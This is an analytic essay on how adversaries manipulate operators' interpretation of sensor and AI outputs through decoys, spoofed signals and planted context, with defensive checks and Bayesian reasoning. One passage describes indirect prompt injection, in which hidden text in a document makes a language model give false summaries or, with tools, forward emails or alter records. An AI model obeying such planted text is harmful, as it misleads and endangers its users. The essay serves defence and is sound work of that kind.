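# How adversaries manipulate the way people interpret sensor and AI outputs, and how to defend against it

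## What it means to manipulate an interpretation

Interpretive manipulation means deliberately causing people to draw a wrong conclusion from the outputs of sensors or AI systems, without breaking into those systems. Its targets are operators, meaning anyone who reads these outputs and decides or advises on them, such as pilots, watch officers, analysts and clinicians. Most of the theory comes from the study of war, but the same methods can work on anyone who acts on instrument readings.

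On the night of 5 January 2025, a Ukrainian soldier in a command post around Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, made a fake radio call, knowing that Russian forces were listening. According to the soldier's account in War on the Rocks in October 2026, the command did not know whether Ukraine still held a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy the next day. The soldier pretended to be in the trench and called the command post for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed, who was apparently a prisoner. They began to patrol the trench and check it, so the Ukrainians knew that the Russians held it.

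The Russian interception worked, in that it picked up a real transmission, but the message was false. The story has a single source, who has since founded a company that develops decoys. The source inferred that the call prompted the patrol because the two were two minutes apart, and that inference looks sound. The case is uncomfortable for defenders because the Russians reacted sensibly. They received a surprising report and sent people to look, as most operators would be trained to do, and this gave the position away because a drone was waiting for it. Anyone who checks a suspect report needs to consider who can watch the check.

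### From the event to the decision

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones made of foam and wood into its air attacks on Ukraine. On radar they look enough like armed attack drones that air defenders treat them as a threat, and War on the Rocks cites media reports that they made up half of the swarms. The example below traces how an air-defence post would handle one that crosses the border.

A radar receives an echo from a harmless aircraft and measures the aircraft's position and speed. Software discards clutter, joins successive echoes into a track, and may pass the track to an AI model that labels it. The display shows the label as a symbol, perhaps with a colour or a confidence figure. A watch officer sees the symbol and concludes, say, that an armed drone is heading for the power station, then decides whether to fire. The officer is wrong about the aircraft, even though the radar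 measured a real echo correctly and nobody tampered with the software.

An adversary can act on such a chain at four places.

| Where the adversary acts | What the adversary does | What the instrument then reports |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the system | Gains access to software, stored data or internal communications, or alters them (system compromise) | Whatever the intruder wants it to |
| On the signal | Sends a signal from outside that an intact receiver accepts as real (false signal), as in GPS spoofing, the counterfeiting of satellite-navigation signals | Something untrue, although the receiver is working as its makers intended |
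| On the scene | Arranges real objects or behaviour (staged scene), as with decoys | The truth about what is there, which invites a wrong conclusion |
| On the context or framing | Supplies reports, images or background information (planted context), or exploits the wording, evidence, tone and layout that present an output (framing) | The truth, in misleading company |

Interpretive manipulation includes manipulating the signal, the scene, and the context or framing. Breaking into the system falls under cyber security. The foam drone is a staged scene. An adversary could also plant context, such as a forged report that evening warning of a mass attack on the power station, which would make the officer more likely to see the drone as armed. If the screen shows every unidentified track in red, that framing has the same effect, and an adversary who knows about it can rely on it.

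Some cases are harder to classify. The Kotlyne call was a radio signal, but it is closer to a staged scene, performed by voice, than to a false signal. The useful test is whether the instrument's own output was true. A spoofed receiver on a ship gives a false position, whereas the Russian interceptors correctly reported that a Ukrainian soldier was on the air asking for help. The distinction matters because it determines which defenses can help. A receiver that can authenticate its signals would protect the ship. A clearer recording of the call would not have exposed the caller, though a different kind of measurement, such as a bearing on the transmitter, might have.

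### What happens in the operator's head

Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms use the term situation awareness for an operator's grasp of what is going on. The standard definition, which the engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1995, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The watch officer perceives a track, understands it as an attack, and projects that it will reach the power station in eight minutes.

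A staged scene or planted context can leave an operator's perception accurate but distort their understanding, and with it their projection of what will happen next. This is hard to notice because an operator who rechecks the screen will find that they read it correctly. A false signal corrupts the earlier step, perception, but the error is no easier to notice because the false number looks like any other number on the display.

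How far operators should trust a system is then a practical question, and they can get it wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting an output when the available evidence should have led the operator to doubt it. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a system whose outputs would still have been worth heeding. The term "disuse" comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 work on how people use automation, where they contrasted it with "misuse", their term for relying too much.

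Whether an officer has relied too much on a system depends on the available evidence. An officer who fires at a foam drone has misidentified it, but if no available evidence could have distinguished it from an armed one, firing was reasonable and there was no overreliance. It would have been overreliance if a second sensor had shown something odd and the officer had dismissed it because the label on the screen seemed clear. After a night of responding to foam drones, the same officer may stop reacting to the label at all. If half of the swarm is carrying explosives, ignoring the label is disuse, which may be what the adversary wanted. Training that only teaches people to be more suspicious will reduce some overreliance by causing disuse.

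### Hiding and showing

*Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1991; first published in 1982) draws on card tricks, animal camouflage, sport and war, and concludes that deception has two basic moves, hiding the real and showing the false. Showing always involves some hiding, because the false thing has to cover a true one, but hiding can usually be done without showing.

Hiding can be divided into three methods. Masking blends the real thing into its background. The Soviet navy once moved a submarine from Murmansk towards Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, so that American listeners would hear the merchant ship instead. Repackaging disguises the real thing as something else. Chinese forces in Korea referred to their corps as divisions and their divisions as regiments, which made them look weaker than they were. Dazzling confuses an opponent who already knows the thing exists. In 1944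 the Germans were bound to notice General Patton's Third Army moving north to relieve Bastogne, so his planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", four of them imaginary.

Showing also has three methods. Mimicking copies some feature of a real thing. Inventing creates a new false thing, such as a rubber tank or a dummy airfield. Decoying draws attention towards a false option, as a quarterback does by looking left and running right. The book's best example of mimicking is also a very pure staged scene. Before Liège in August 1914, the Germans assembled an assault force of about 20,000 men from units of five different corps, each wearing its own corps' genuine patches. Five full corps would have had about 150,000 men, and the Belgians, who had seen the patches, withdrew their infantry screen from the fortress.

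People protecting an operations team are more likely to overlook hiding than false displays, because they tend to think of a deceptive output as something on the screen that should not be there. An empty screen is also an output that operators act on. The listeners tracking the merchant ship had a correct contact with the right sound signature, and their only mistake would have been to assume that the ship was alone.

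### Certain and wrong, or merely unsure

Bell and Whaley's scheme describes what the deceiver does, while a second piece of theory concerns the state in which the target ends up. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA's research office, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) defined deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". This definition separates deception from lying, because a liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one. The study also lists three aims in order: to condition the target's beliefs, to influence the target's actions, and to benefit from those actions. Daniel and colleagues complain that people often call a deception successful once it has achieved the first aim, when the proper measure is the third.

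They then distinguish two variants. A misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong alternative attractive. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain, and it exploited Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come first. They quote Whaley's judgment that this left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". An ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. Under Plan Bodyguard, which covered the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies posed invasion threats to Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Hitler did not have to believe any one of these threats for the plan to work. His inability to rule them out helped to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that he needed more in France.

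In practice the variants overlap, and Daniel and colleagues suggest treating them as the ends of a scale from confusion to misdirection. Fortitude South, the plan that presented Normandy as a preliminary to a larger landing at Calais, was perhaps three-quarters of the way to full misdirection just before D-Day, since the German generals were fairly sure of Calais but still had troops from Belgium to Cherbourg. A deception meant to mislead tends to end up only confusing its target, because prudent commanders seldom stake everything on a single interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists found both kinds of deception in a later US Army manual, which lists delay and operational paralysis among the effects of added ambiguity.

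The Kotlyne call achieved the third aim even if no Russian believed it. The Russians held the trench, so a voice claiming to be a Ukrainian inside it was more likely to puzzle than convince them, and their doubt was enough to bring the patrol out.

The two variants also exploit different weaknesses. Misleading deception exploits overreliance, because it needs the operator to accept one reading too readily. Deception that adds ambiguity can succeed by making a good system seem useless. An operator who decides that the display is no longer informative has also drawn a wrong conclusion, and will act on it or fail to act.

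Magruder's principle, familiar to military planners, holds that it is easier to reinforce an existing belief than to create a new one. In an essay in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, Richards Heuer argues that preconceptions shape perception so strongly that even a victim alerted to possible deception will tend to favour the first hypothesis and prefer consistent data to complete data. If he is right, a warning alone is a weak defence, and an adversary often needs only to plant context that matches what the operator expects.

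### Supplying the reasons

Soviet theorists used the term "reflexive control" for getting an opponent to freely choose the decision one had picked for them. Vladimir Lefebvre, who developed the theory from the 1960s, described it as a process in which "one enemy transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another", a definition quoted in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004). *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986) gives a version that stresses that the target decides voluntarily. The adversary supplies the premises from which the operator reasons, without force or hacking.

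The theory has two parts that a defender can use. One is the filter, the stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true data from false and useful data from useless. The deceiver looks for the filter's weak link. A team's filter includes its standing assumptions, its favourite indicators and its habit of trusting one feed above the others, and an adversary may know these better than the team does.

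The other part is the degree of reflex, which is how deeply each side models the other. A side that ignores its opponent has degree zero. A side that models an opponent who is not modelling it back has degree one, and a side that takes an opponent's first-degree reasoning into account has degree two. At Kotlyne, the Russians listening in treated the Ukrainians as people talking to one another, which is degree one. The caller knew this and spoke for the Russians to hear, which is degree two. To avoid being deceived, a Russian officer would have had to ask whether the call was meant to be overheard, and what the caller would see if the garrison moved. According to the theory, the side with the higher degree has the better chance. This is plausible, but the theory doesn't specify when to stop adding degrees. An operator who assumes that every signal is staged will reject genuine signals too,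 which is a form of disuse.

The evidence that reflexive control works is weaker than its vocabulary suggests. Thomas reports that some Russians saw the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme, as reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. But in hindsight almost any bad decision can look like the work of a clever opponent. Interpretations of the concept also vary, and *Reflexive Control* (de Goeij, 2023) reviews the literature on them. More recently, in September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in an operation called Vivaldi, in which a special unit worked to create "a picture on the battlefield that does not correspond to the reality". The corps' commander called deception a key factor, but the corps had also struck Russian drone teams and says it suppressed around 20,000 drones, so it is hard to say how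 much the false picture contributed.

### What an AI model changes

When Lefebvre and Whaley were writing, people did most of the interpreting. A radar produced a blip and a person decided what it was. Models now do part of that work by labelling tracks or merging reports from several sensors, and a language model can write up the result. An analyst who used to get forty intercepts and a map may now get a paragraph stating that a battalion is preparing to cross the river. In Endsley's terms, the models have already done the perception and comprehension, and often the projection too. The operator perceives a text about the situation, which may leave out small details that could have raised a doubt, such as an odd bearing or a source that has been wrong before.

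A faint echo looks faint on a radar screen, but an AI-written sentence about it reads as smoothly as one about a strong echo, unless the designers make the system express that uncertainty in its wording. The written report also hides where the adversary intervened. If a staged scene fools the model, the operator receives a report in the same style and layout as a correct one.

It is unclear whether adversaries already exploit this on the battlefield. Thomas wrote in 2004 that reflexive control could target computers as well as minds, and War on the Rocks argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. The same article acknowledges that the reaction observed at Kotlyne was human and that the effect on classifiers is only proposed, since outsiders cannot observe what a military classifier decides. An earlier War on the Rocks essay,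 *Military Deception* (2019), argues more generally that any method of fusing data from many sensors is limited by its designers' assumptions, so wrong assumptions will produce wrong conclusions however capable the machine.

But Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the Russian officers whom Thomas discusses, thought computers would make reflexive control harder, because a side that can process more data and calculate more options can more easily see through a trick. The decoy-maker in War on the Rocks also concedes that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a fake signature that matches them, so a new decoy probably works only for a short time.

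A model that has compared thousands of tracks may well catch a repeated trick that a tired officer would miss, but still fail the first time an adversary tries a new one. When it fails, every post running that model is likely to get the same wrong label at the same time, whereas ten watch officers each looking at a raw screen might at least have disagreed.

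## Telling manipulation from intrusion and from ordinary error

When every post running the same model gets the same wrong label at once, the cause could be a break-in, a new decoy or a faulty software update, though people tend to suspect a break-in. Each cause calls for a different response, often from different people. The table compares a conventional cyber attack, which compromises the system, with interpretive manipulation and a plain fault.

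| | Conventional cyber attack | Interpretive manipulation | Plain fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Software, stored data or internal communications | The signals, scenes or reports that reach the system or the operator from outside | A component, a setting or a data entry, by accident |
| Access the adversary needs | A way in, such as a stolen password or a software flaw | None to the system, only a means of reaching a sensor or something the operator reads | There is no adversary |
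| Traces | Logins, changed files and odd network traffic, unless the intruder erases them | Few in the system; outside it, perhaps a transmitter, a decoy or a report that nobody can trace | Error messages, a maintenance history, the same error on quiet days |
| Who can notice | Mainly security staff | Operators, and colleagues with another view of the same event | Operators and maintenance staff |
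| What repairs it | Removing the intruder, restoring clean software, changing passwords | Correcting the conclusion, bringing in a source the adversary did not reach, warning others who saw the same thing | Replacing, recalibrating or correcting the faulty part |

Exploited framing fits the middle column except for the repair. If an adversary relies on a screen that shows every unidentified track in red, the lasting repair is to redesign the screen.

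### What a clean log shows

Security staff judge whether a machine is sound mainly by comparing its software with a trusted copy and searching its logs for unauthorised access. These checks can show that someone changed the machine, but not whether the data it received were true. A navigation receiver that accepts a counterfeit GPS signal may pass every check, and its log will accurately record false positions. When a sensor tracks a foam decoy drone, even the logged speed and position are correct, because the object is real.

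Suppose an officer has learned from a phone call to the harbour that a ship is not where the screen shows it. A clean log then makes intrusion less likely, and so manipulation or a fault more likely, but it would be a mistake to take the clean log as a reason to believe the screen.

### Where the idea comes from

In the mid-1990s, the defence analyst Martin Libicki called this a "semantic attack". *What Is Information Warfare?* contrasts it with hacking, which makes systems fail. A system under semantic attack keeps running, and people perceive it as running correctly, but it "will generate answers at variance with reality". In one of his examples, an adversary fools a nuclear power system's seismic sensors and makes it shut down for an earthquake that never happened. In another, an adversary feeds bad data to a medical server that gathers case histories from doctors and recalculates how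 well each drug works, until a good drug looks useless.

Libicki thought all this was speculative in 1995. He described attacks that fool the machine, and he expected that by the time such servers existed, digital signatures would keep out spoofed data and human overseers would catch what a computer had wrongly accepted. He also proposed sensors "redundant by type and distribution", which is still good advice.

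In *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2000) adopted Libicki's division of attacks into physical attacks on computers and wires, syntactic attacks on the logic of software, and semantic attacks, which he described as targeting the way people assign meaning to content. His example of a semantic attack was a forged email of 25 August 2000 that appeared to come from the company Emulex and announced that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. The press-release service Internet Wire published it without checking, financial news sites repeated it, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax was exposed.

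Schneier concluded that digital signatures and integrity checks would not be enough, because semantic attacks exploit the way people interact with computers. The Emulex case only partly supports him. Authenticating the sender would have exposed the forged email, but it would not have helped against a genuine executive who lied. Nor does it help an air-defence post, since radar echoes are not digitally signed. Schneier also observed that the people who lost most had set up automatic sell orders. Those sales did not depend on a person misreading the news, so this part of the harm was closer to Libicki's fooled machine.

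Two of the essay's ideas reappear in *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003), the fullest early treatment of the subject. It defines a cognitive hack as an attack on an information system that succeeds only if it changes what users perceive and then what they do. "Autonomous" attacks, by contrast, run entirely within computers and networks and do not depend on fooling anyone. The paper points out that a cognitive attack may corrupt no hardware or software and involve no unauthorised access. Following Carl Landwehr's 1981 work, the field of computer security had long defined its task as protection against unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding of information. That definition does not cover misinformation that arrives by a permitted route.

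They also observed that most security work concentrates on the period before anyone posts the misinformation, while legal remedies come after a user has acted on it. They wanted tools for the time between posting and action. An operations team has the same interval to work in, though a watch officer may have only minutes.

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (Schneier, 2026) recommends a scheme by K. Melton that runs from the senses up to culture. The scheme places most exploits in a fast, automatic stage of interpretation between perception and conscious thought. Its computer terms for the mind are an analogy rather than a finding, but it suggests one reason operators can give unreliable accounts of how they were deceived. They may have classified a track as a threat before they began to reason about it.

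### A ship in the wrong place

Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite-navigation receiver. The standard broadcast has no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a message in a ship's name. Suppose a watch officer's screen shows a warship heading for a foreign harbour where it has no reason to be. This has at least five possible causes, and each has a check that helps distinguish it from the others.

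| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has hacked the display (system compromise) | Compare the screen with the receiver's raw messages and with a display on a separate network | The track on the screen does not match the raw messages |
| Someone has falsified the broadcast (false signal) | Look at the reported position with radar, a camera or a satellite image | The messages are real but there is no ship there |
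| A real ship is acting as a decoy (staged scene) | Identify the ship by sight, then look for what is moving elsewhere | A ship is there, but it is the wrong one, or its voyage makes sense only as something to be watched |
| The track is true and a false report has coloured it (planted context) | Read the track again without the report, and trace the report to its origin | The voyage looks ordinary without the report, and nobody can vouch for the report |
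| Equipment or data entry is at fault | Search the history of the ship and the receiver, and swap the suspect part | The same error appears on other days or with unrelated ships, and stops after the swap |

The comparison with the raw messages should usually come first, because it is quick and needs no one outside the room. If the messages are real but the ship is absent, the officer needs to know who sent them. A radio bearing that leads to a transmitter on shore suggests an impostor. If the bearing leads to the ship itself, away from its reported position, the crew may be lying or someone may be spoofing its GPS. An honest crew can check for spoofing by comparing the GPS position with radar ranges to the coast.

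In June 2021, USNI News reported that AIS data had shown two NATO warships, the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odesa late on 18 June. The tracks led to within about two nautical miles of the harbour entrance at Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in occupied Crimea. But live webcams in Odesa showed that both ships had stayed in port.

The webcams showed that the ships had not made the voyage, and a decoy could have produced tracks in their names only by sending false messages. An ordinary fault is unlikely to have given two ships from different navies the same false voyage. But the webcams could not show how the false data got in. Public tracking sites collect messages from many receivers, some run by volunteers, so a culprit could have transmitted false messages by radio or uploaded invented ones through a contributor's feed. Data from other owners'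 receivers within range of the supposed route would have helped to distinguish these two methods. A navy with its own receiver could also have checked that receiver's raw messages.

The false tracks could also have worked as planted context. On 23 June, HMS Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces confronted it. An observer who had believed the earlier tracks would have been more likely to see a pattern of provocation, while one who knew they were fake might have dismissed the genuine track as well, which would have been a case of disuse.

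Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, searched AIS data for similar tracks and found false ones for nearly a hundred warships. He could check the tracks against satellite images where images of the reported positions existed. That method suits an investigation, but an officer who must act within minutes needs a radar or camera that already covers the reported position.

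### Cases near the boundary

Aviation writers sometimes call GPS spoofing a cyber attack. *GPS spoofing* (Hytten, 2024), an article from Norway's civil aviation authority, calls it "a form of cyberattack". Hytten passes on recommendations to train crews to recognise the signs, fit equipment that can detect false signals, share information about interference quickly, and keep other sources of navigation such as inertial systems, which work out position from the aircraft's own motion. None of these involves searching the aircraft's systems for an intruder. By the test of access, spoofing is a false signal rather than an intrusion. Calling it a cyber attack does some harm if it leads an airline to hand the problem to its IT department alone, because the crew will see the false position and perhaps hear a false terrain warning.

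Text hidden in a document is a harder case. A language model that summarises documents receives its instructions and the document through the same channel, so it may follow a sentence in the document as though its user had written it. Planting such instructions is called indirect prompt injection. An adversary can put them in parts of the document that a person would not see. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes demonstrations in which planted text made a system produce incorrect summaries or conceal certain sources.

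Nobody has broken into anything at this point, and the model's software is unchanged, but the summary is false, so the case resembles GPS spoofing more than a decoy. The hidden text differs from a spoofed GPS signal in that it acts as a command. If the model has tools, the same command might make it forward emails or alter records, which would be system compromise. Planting the document in an organisation's own database without permission is also system compromise, since it alters stored data. An analyst can often expose a false summary by reading the original, but only security staff or the supplier can change what the model is able to do when it reads such a document. Unlike most manipulation, this kind may leave good evidence, because the hidden text is still in the file.

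Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to the engineer Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the process, so the plant looked normal to its operators. This was system compromise because the attackers altered the controllers, but it misled the operators as a false signal would.

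Stuxnet also shows the limit of relying on a machine's own records, because an intruder who can falsify readings can falsify the log of those readings. Another version of the code changed the speed of the rotors, and Langner remarked that staff could have heard this had they taken off their ear protection. The sound did not pass through the compromised controllers, so someone standing in the hall could have discovered that the display was wrong, even though removing the malware required specialists.

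### Whether the difference is only one of degree

These cases support an argument that intrusion and manipulation are two ends of one scale. Cybenko and colleagues do not separate them cleanly. Their formal definition refers to "gaining access to, or breaking into" a system to change a user's behaviour, but they extend it to web fraud and propaganda that involve no break-in. Their examples include an intruder who altered a Yahoo news story. Libicki's definition is based on the result, an apparently healthy system that gives wrong answers, and Stuxnet fits it well. An adversary can combine methods, perhaps by breaking into a mailbox to learn what a team expects and then staging a scene to match, and the officer looking at the screen sees the same false track whichever methods are used.

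Telling manipulation from intrusion matters because the two require different people to respond. If someone has altered the display, security staff have to isolate it, find out how the intruder got in, restore clean software and treat everything else on that network as doubtful. If the track came from a false broadcast, the display is working properly and may still be the best one available. Operators then need another sensor to check the reported position, and other ships and stations need a warning.

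Confusing manipulation with intrusion does harm either way. A watch centre that mistakes a false signal for an intrusion and takes its display offline to hunt for the intruder has blinded itself, which may be what the adversary wanted. If there is an intruder and the team only tells its officers to cross-check more carefully, the intruder keeps their access and may read the instruction.

A team often cannot tell at first whether it faces manipulation, intrusion or ordinary error. It can start by checking a source outside the suspect system, such as a camera, a phone call or another service's radar, which helps in every case. Meanwhile, security staff can examine the system. The display can stay on, marked as doubtful, unless there is reason to think it is unsafe to use. The division of labour becomes important once the evidence points to one cause.

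### How far the security catalogues reach

A team checking whether it has covered this risk will probably turn to a standard list of attacks. Three such lists are widely used for AI systems, and none covers misleading the reader as a separate topic, though one entry comes close.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether they make a system unavailable, violate its integrity or expose private information, with further classes for misuse and for attacks through suppliers. For models that classify or predict, they define an integrity violation as interference that forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives". Many false signals and altered images can meet that definition, but a good decoy may not, because a model that labels a drone-shaped object as a drone has arguably performed as intended. The section on injected text covers some effects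 on the reader, including wrong summaries and a demonstration in which a model tried to persuade its user to reveal a name. But the taxonomy treats that demonstration as a loss of privacy, and the defences it describes for injected text, such as further training and filtering, act largely on the model.

In an earlier essay for IEEE Spectrum, David Danks argued that the main danger of such attacks on military AI was the corruption of human situation awareness. He hoped people would usually catch the errors, since a few altered pixels don't make a person mistake a turtle for a rifle. But he recognized that they might not, because surveillance systems handle too much data for anyone to inspect it all, and some process it on the sensor and may not keep the original image. Defenders can address the last problem by requiring systems to keep the originals long enough for someone to look at them.

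The American non-profit MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI. Its nearest entry is *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, in which an adversary uses prompts to make a language model's response look trustworthy. The adversary may adjust the tone, links, suggested next steps, document details or citations. A sub-entry, *Citations*, lists wrong citations, invented ones, and correct citations of data that the adversary supplied. The last is the most troublesome for an analyst, because checking the reference will confirm what the model reported. Both entries address framing directly, but only in the output of AI systems. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, includes both but does not yet link either to any of the digital objects it uses to connect attacks with countermeasures.

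The remaining catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In an earlier edition of its list for language-model applications, OWASP's *LLM09*, headed "Overreliance", covered people who trust wrong output without checking it. The 2025 edition replaced it with OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which shifts the focus from the reader to the model's false output and lists the model's own fabrications as a major cause. Neither entry requires an adversary. In the current edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, misinformation ranks seventh and prompt injection first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

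The closest entry is in a separate OWASP list for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which confident, polished explanations led operators to approve harmful actions. They present the whole list as drawn from experience, but their announcement names an example incident for six of the ten risks and not for this one, so defenders cannot judge from it how often this happens.

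A team could therefore work through all three catalogues without considering a foam drone that a radar tracks correctly, or a ship's accurate track beside a planted report. A team that uses them as a checklist should also ask, for each output someone acts on, what an outsider could change without touching the system that would make a competent operator misread the output.

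## Working out what a report is worth when it can be faked

An operator who knows that an outsider could have faked a report still has to decide what to do with it. It is usually a mistake to discard the report or to read it as if nobody had a reason to fake it. With Bayes' rule, the operator can work out from two numbers how much to believe the report.

One is how likely the claim was before the report arrived, which is easiest to write as odds. If 20 sites out of 100 hold a missile launcher, the odds that any one site holds a launcher are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The other number is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the new odds:

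odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that a claim is true, however alarming it sounds, because the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. People tend to judge a detector by how often it finds the real thing, which is only the numerator of the ratio. An adversary who cannot tamper with the detector can still raise the denominator by making the same report appear when the claim is false.

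### Decoys among the launchers

In an invented example, an air force is watching 100 sites, of which 20 hold launchers and 80 are empty. Its AI detector flags 90% of the launchers (18 alerts) and 5% of the empty sites (4 alerts), so 18 of the 22 alerts, or 82%, are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 18 to 4.

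The adversary then puts decoys on 40 of the empty sites, and the detector flags 80% of them.

| | Alerts before the decoys | Alerts after the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers (20 sites) | 18 | 18 |
| Decoys (none, then 40 sites) | 0 | 32 |
| Empty sites (80, then 40) | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 52 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 82% | 35% |

The detector still flags 90% of launchers and 5% of empty sites, so rerunning its acceptance tests would show no change, and security staff would find no intruder. But it now flags 34 of the 80 sites that have no launcher (42.5%), which cuts the likelihood ratio of an alert from 18 to about 2. The ratio depends on what is at the sites as well as on the detector, so a figure from a manufacturer's trial holds only while the sites resemble those in the trial.

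### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the air force adds a second sensor that flags 80% of launchers, 20% of decoys and 2% of empty sites, and counts only the sites that both sensors flag. On average, the second sensor also flags 14.4 of the 18 detected launchers, 6.4 of the 32 decoys and almost none of the empty sites. Launchers then make up 69% of the counted sites, but the second sensor rejects 3.6 launchers that the detector had found.

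If the second sensor flags 80% of decoys instead, 25.6 of them pass and only 36% of double alerts are real. The air force is then barely better off than with the detector alone, though it has bought another sensor and still excludes the same 3.6 launchers by requiring both alerts. A second source helps only where the adversary must deceive it by different means. Another camera of the same kind, or another model trained on the same pictures, will probably flag the same decoys.

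A team has to test with decoys to find out which kind of second sensor it has. Without decoys, the two versions behave identically, and 99% of double alerts are real with either.

These calculations also assume that a decoy that fools the detector is no more likely than any other decoy to fool the second sensor. This assumption favors the defender, because a well-made decoy may fool both sensors and a poorly made one may fool neither. If the same 32 decoys fool both sensors, only 31% of double alerts are real. A double alert is then slightly weaker evidence than a single one, because the second sensor has rejected some real launchers but none of the decoys that fooled the detector.

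Sources can also agree on something false without any adversary. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) examines networks of radio stations that locate drones together. When a signal bounces off a wall on its way out and back, the drone appears to be in the wrong place, and several stations can agree on that position because they all receive the same reflection. Written reports that all derive from one source have the same weakness.

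Even a good second source protects only against an adversary who has not prepared to fool it. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025) describes a US Army exercise in Germany early that year, in which a brigade placed radio emitters beside inflatable guns and hid its real artillery elsewhere. The opposing force picked up the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm them, and fired on the decoys on three occasions. The brigade's radars tracked the shells back to the opposing guns, which were then destroyed by simulated return fire.

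The opposing force followed good practice by checking a radio detection by eye. The two sources were independent, since an emitter cannot fake a visual sighting and a silent balloon cannot fake a radio signal, but the brigade had used both decoys. This account comes from the brigade's commander, who did not say how many times the other side looked and was not fooled, so it shows that the trick can work but not how often.

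### Dismissing every alert

When nearly two in three alerts are false, a tired analyst may decide the alerts are no longer worth reading and so miss all 18 launchers the detector found.

The alerts in the example are still informative. A flagged site has a 35% chance of holding a launcher, compared with 4% (2 of 48) for an unflagged site. An analyst with time to check 52 sites would find 18 launchers by following the alerts and about 10 by picking sites at random. Ignoring the alerts would be disuse, even if the false ones have reduced people's trust in alarms.

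Ignoring the system may also be what the adversary wants. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, point out that a flood of decoys would keep analysts busy until their side was "forced to ignore the AI system". Doubting an alert also takes time, which helps the deceiver. UNITED24 Media quotes Talanov, a maker of inflatable decoys, as saying that a drone operator who correctly suspects a decoy still loses time because of the uncertainty. Talanov has a commercial interest in decoys, but two US air-defence officers make a similar point in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, writing that the real unit has often fired or moved by the time analysts identify a Ukrainian decoy.

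When an alert has only a 35% chance of being real, a better response is to change what it triggers. That chance seldom justifies firing a scarce missile, but it may easily justify another look with a different instrument. The exercise in Germany showed that responding can expose the defender, so the second look is better if it is hard to detect.

### Asking what it would cost to fake

The launcher example gave the detector's rate on decoys, but in practice an operator seldom knows how often an adversary would produce a given report falsely. The operator can instead weigh each piece of evidence by how much money and effort it would take to fake. If a report takes almost none to fake, an adversary with a motive will probably fake it, so the report is nearly as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. If faking it would take more than the adversary could gain, the report will seldom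 appear unless it is true.

The money and effort a fake takes matter only relative to what the adversary gains from it. The fake radio call at Kotlyne took the Ukrainians a minute of acting. Russia's foam and wooden drones cost under $10,000 each, according to War on the Rocks, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. The most expensive inflatable tanks cost up to $100,000, but one can still be worth buying if it saves a real tank.

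These costs can fall. According to War on the Rocks, adding radio emitters and heat signatures makes inflatable armour expensive. But TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, which summarises a November 2026 *Daily Telegraph* investigation, puts the price of some replica aircraft at several hundred dollars. Chinese manufacturers also advertise models that imitate heat and radio signatures, though these are sales claims and the cheapest replicas may lack such features. Even so, a team that relies on a heat camera to expose decoys should check every few months whether the camera still exposes them.

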